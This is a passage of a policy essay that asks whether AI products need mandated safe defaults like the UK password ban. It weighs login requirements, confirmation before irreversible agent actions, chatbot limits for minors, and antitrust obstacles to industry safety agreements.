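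The government does not seem to have announced a bill that would make the AI code binding on sellers. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* promised to consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying "We will legislate wherever necessary." The plans concern serious incidents, near misses and the protection of services such as hospitals. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment a week later on learning from AI security incidents, with a consultation and detailed rules to follow.

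None of this affects the default settings of an AI product. The password ban covers a smart speaker with a built-in AI assistant, but not an AI agent installed on a laptop.

### What an AI version of the password ban would say

The password ban fits in one sentence, an inspector can check it with two cameras, and compliance removes the defect completely. The incidents in the two previous sections suggest three candidates for an AI version:

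- Software that takes instructions over a network must refuse them from other machines until its owner has set up a login.
- An agent must get its user's confirmation before it does something that it cannot undo.
- A chatbot must keep adult features off for minors.

| Candidate | Can an inspector check it? | How fast would it age? | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login before network access | Yes, in minutes | Slowly | One set-up step, for a few owners |
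| Confirmation before irreversible actions | Only by repeated testing | Fast | Interruptions, and no unattended work |
| Adult features off for minors | The settings, yes; the content and age checks, with difficulty | Moderately | Age checks for adults, limits for teenagers |

One rule would require AI products to have a login before they accept orders over a network. An inspector could test this by installing a fresh copy on one computer and trying to give it orders from another without logging in. The rule would also cover products with no login, which can satisfy the UK's ban on universal default passwords. It would probably stay useful for a long time, since Cui and Stolfo's 2010 scan would have justified almost the same rule. But some agents take orders through messaging apps, where there is no open connection to test, so the rule should limit who may give an agent orders by any route.

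Most users would notice nothing, because they run the software on the computer they are using. Developers would have slightly more to do, because they often run programs in a container, a sealed package that may have to accept outside connections to work. In that case, the maker would have to create a login the first time the program starts.

To enforce a rule that AI agents must ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, an inspector has to decide which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, for example, while sending an email is not. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next. If an agent failed to ask in 2 percent of the cases where it should, an inspector who tried 50 cases would miss the fault more than a third of the time. The inspector would need to try about 150 cases to have a 95 percent chance of catching it, and the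 result might soon be out of date if the maker changed the model.

The burden on users depends on how often they are asked. If one in 50 of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example were irreversible, a careful user would get 200 questions and spend 33 minutes on them, instead of 28 hours on questions about every action. The answers might still be poor, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Agents that work overnight would have to stop at the first irreversible action.

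A better rule would require approval from something other than the agent itself, such as a person or a second model. An inspector could easily confirm that this check exists and is on by default, but measuring how well it works would take repeated testing.

**Adult features off for minors.** An inspector can open an account as a 13-year-old, check whether memory and notifications are off, and wait an hour to see whether the session ends. The chatbot's replies are much harder to check, as the tests of ChatGPT for Teens showed, and testing the age checks would take a large group of people whose ages are known. The time limits in Adam's Law are as easy to check as a password, but the law also requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery", which somebody has to judge.

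Rules like these will need revision as products change. The June 2026 version of the bill required a mode that deleted a child's conversations within 48 hours, but the final law instead turns off the chatbot's use of past conversations. A list of features to disable also can't include features that nobody has invented yet.

The login rule is the most similar to the password ban. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will probably require something like it from December 2027, but neither the UK nor California has an equivalent for software that people install themselves.

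### Objections and replies

**Rules can keep a poor default in place.** If a law in 2025 had required coding agents to ask before every command, it would have made Claude Code's original default mandatory and kept Anthropic from switching to auto mode, which is probably safer for most users. CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime* makes a similar complaint about the act, calling it unworkable and based on outdated assumptions.

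One way to keep a law from locking in an incomplete or outdated fix is to put the goal in the law and the details in technical standards, which are easier to revise. The EU does this, but it is slow. The first standard supporting the act came out on November 18, 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Another way is to legislate only where the fix is complete and unlikely to change, as with logins. The risk of locking in such a fix is a good reason not to mandate permission prompts, but it is a weak argument against banning agents that follow instructions from strangers.

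**Companies may do only what the rules require.** A company that has complied can tell customers and courts that it has done enough. Some device makers seem to have done the minimum under the UK rules, publishing a contact for security reports but dealing with few of the reports on time. An AI company could similarly add a required confirmation box and spend less on making the model itself resistant to attack.

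A legal minimum need not discourage companies from doing more, mainly because under the EU directive a seller that meets the minimum can still have to pay for a defective product. A minimum matters most for companies that would otherwise do less. Anthropic and OpenAI already go beyond what any law requires of their agents, and a rule about logins seems unlikely to make them stop.

**Small and open-source makers carry a heavier burden.** The American Innovators Network told California lawmakers that Adam's Law would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed an earlier version unless lawmakers amended it, but called the bill an important step in the right direction. The cost objection is convincing for audits. If an audit cost $50,000, a company with ten million young users would pay half a cent per user, while a company with a thousand would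 pay $50 per user.

Lawmakers did reduce that burden. The June version required an audit every year, with the full report going to the Attorney General. The final version requires an audit every two years, with a summary going to the Attorney General and the full report available on request if there is cause. Lawmakers made other parts stricter, such as the limit on notifications, which had applied only at certain hours.

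A login rule costs a small maker very little, because it takes little code and no outside assessor. Free software is harder to regulate, because there may be no seller, and anyone can remove the login from their own copy. The EU act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the guidance explains which open-source software the act covers and gives 67 practical examples, with small firms particularly in mind.

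One objection to these rules is that users will switch the protection off. Most Claude Code users have already skipped or silenced some permission prompts, and a law requiring more prompts would probably push others to turn off every check. The objection is weak for settings that people rarely notice, such as a factory password, because most owners leave them alone.

Adam's Law lets only a parent change the defaults. The two-hour limit covers only chatbots under one company's control, so a teenager who reaches it can still open another company's chatbot. The law is therefore better at stopping one company from profiting from very long use than at capping a teenager's total time.

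### Agreement among rivals

Companies could also agree on safer defaults themselves. An agreement they could enforce would solve the problem of the two camera makers who each did best by waiting, and they could update it faster than a legislature could update a law.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to AI companies cooperating on safety, at least in the United States. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development in favour of safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers sued the companies six days later on behalf of paying customers across the country. They argue that their subscriptions are worth less if the companies agree to progress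 more slowly than competition would require.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start.

The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one, and a company that slows down for its own reasons doesn't break antitrust law. OpenAI's decision, ten days after the suit, to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would help the plaintiffs only if they could show that the companies arranged it together.

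If there was an agreement, its safety purpose might not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on engineers competing on price, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors could not defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Joint technical standards are usually easier to defend, because they can help customers and need not reduce what companies sell.

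An agreement on defaults could fall on either side of this line. If coding-agent makers agreed to turn on a review step by default and let customers turn it off, nobody would lose a product they wanted. If they agreed to remove the option of working without checks, customers would lose something that Claude Code users often chose. An agreement to limit teenagers to two hours a day would directly restrict how much of the service the companies supply, even though California will soon require the same limit by law.

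Companies can also use standards to shut out rivals. In a 1988 case, makers of steel electrical pipe had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down competing plastic pipe, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. A few large AI companies could do something similar by agreeing on a safeguard that only they can afford.

Companies run much less legal risk when they ask a government to impose the rule, because US law generally protects lobbying. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the antitrust lawsuit say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law also binds companies that would never have joined an agreement. OpenAI took this route in early 2026, when it and Common Sense Media proposed a California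 ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after child safety groups and others objected that the legislature should decide. Lawmakers built on the measure's framework in Adam's Law.

But companies that help write a rule can also exempt their own products from it. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot laws so that some of their key products are exempt. An exempt product keeps its riskier default, and competitors that have to comply may lose customers to it.
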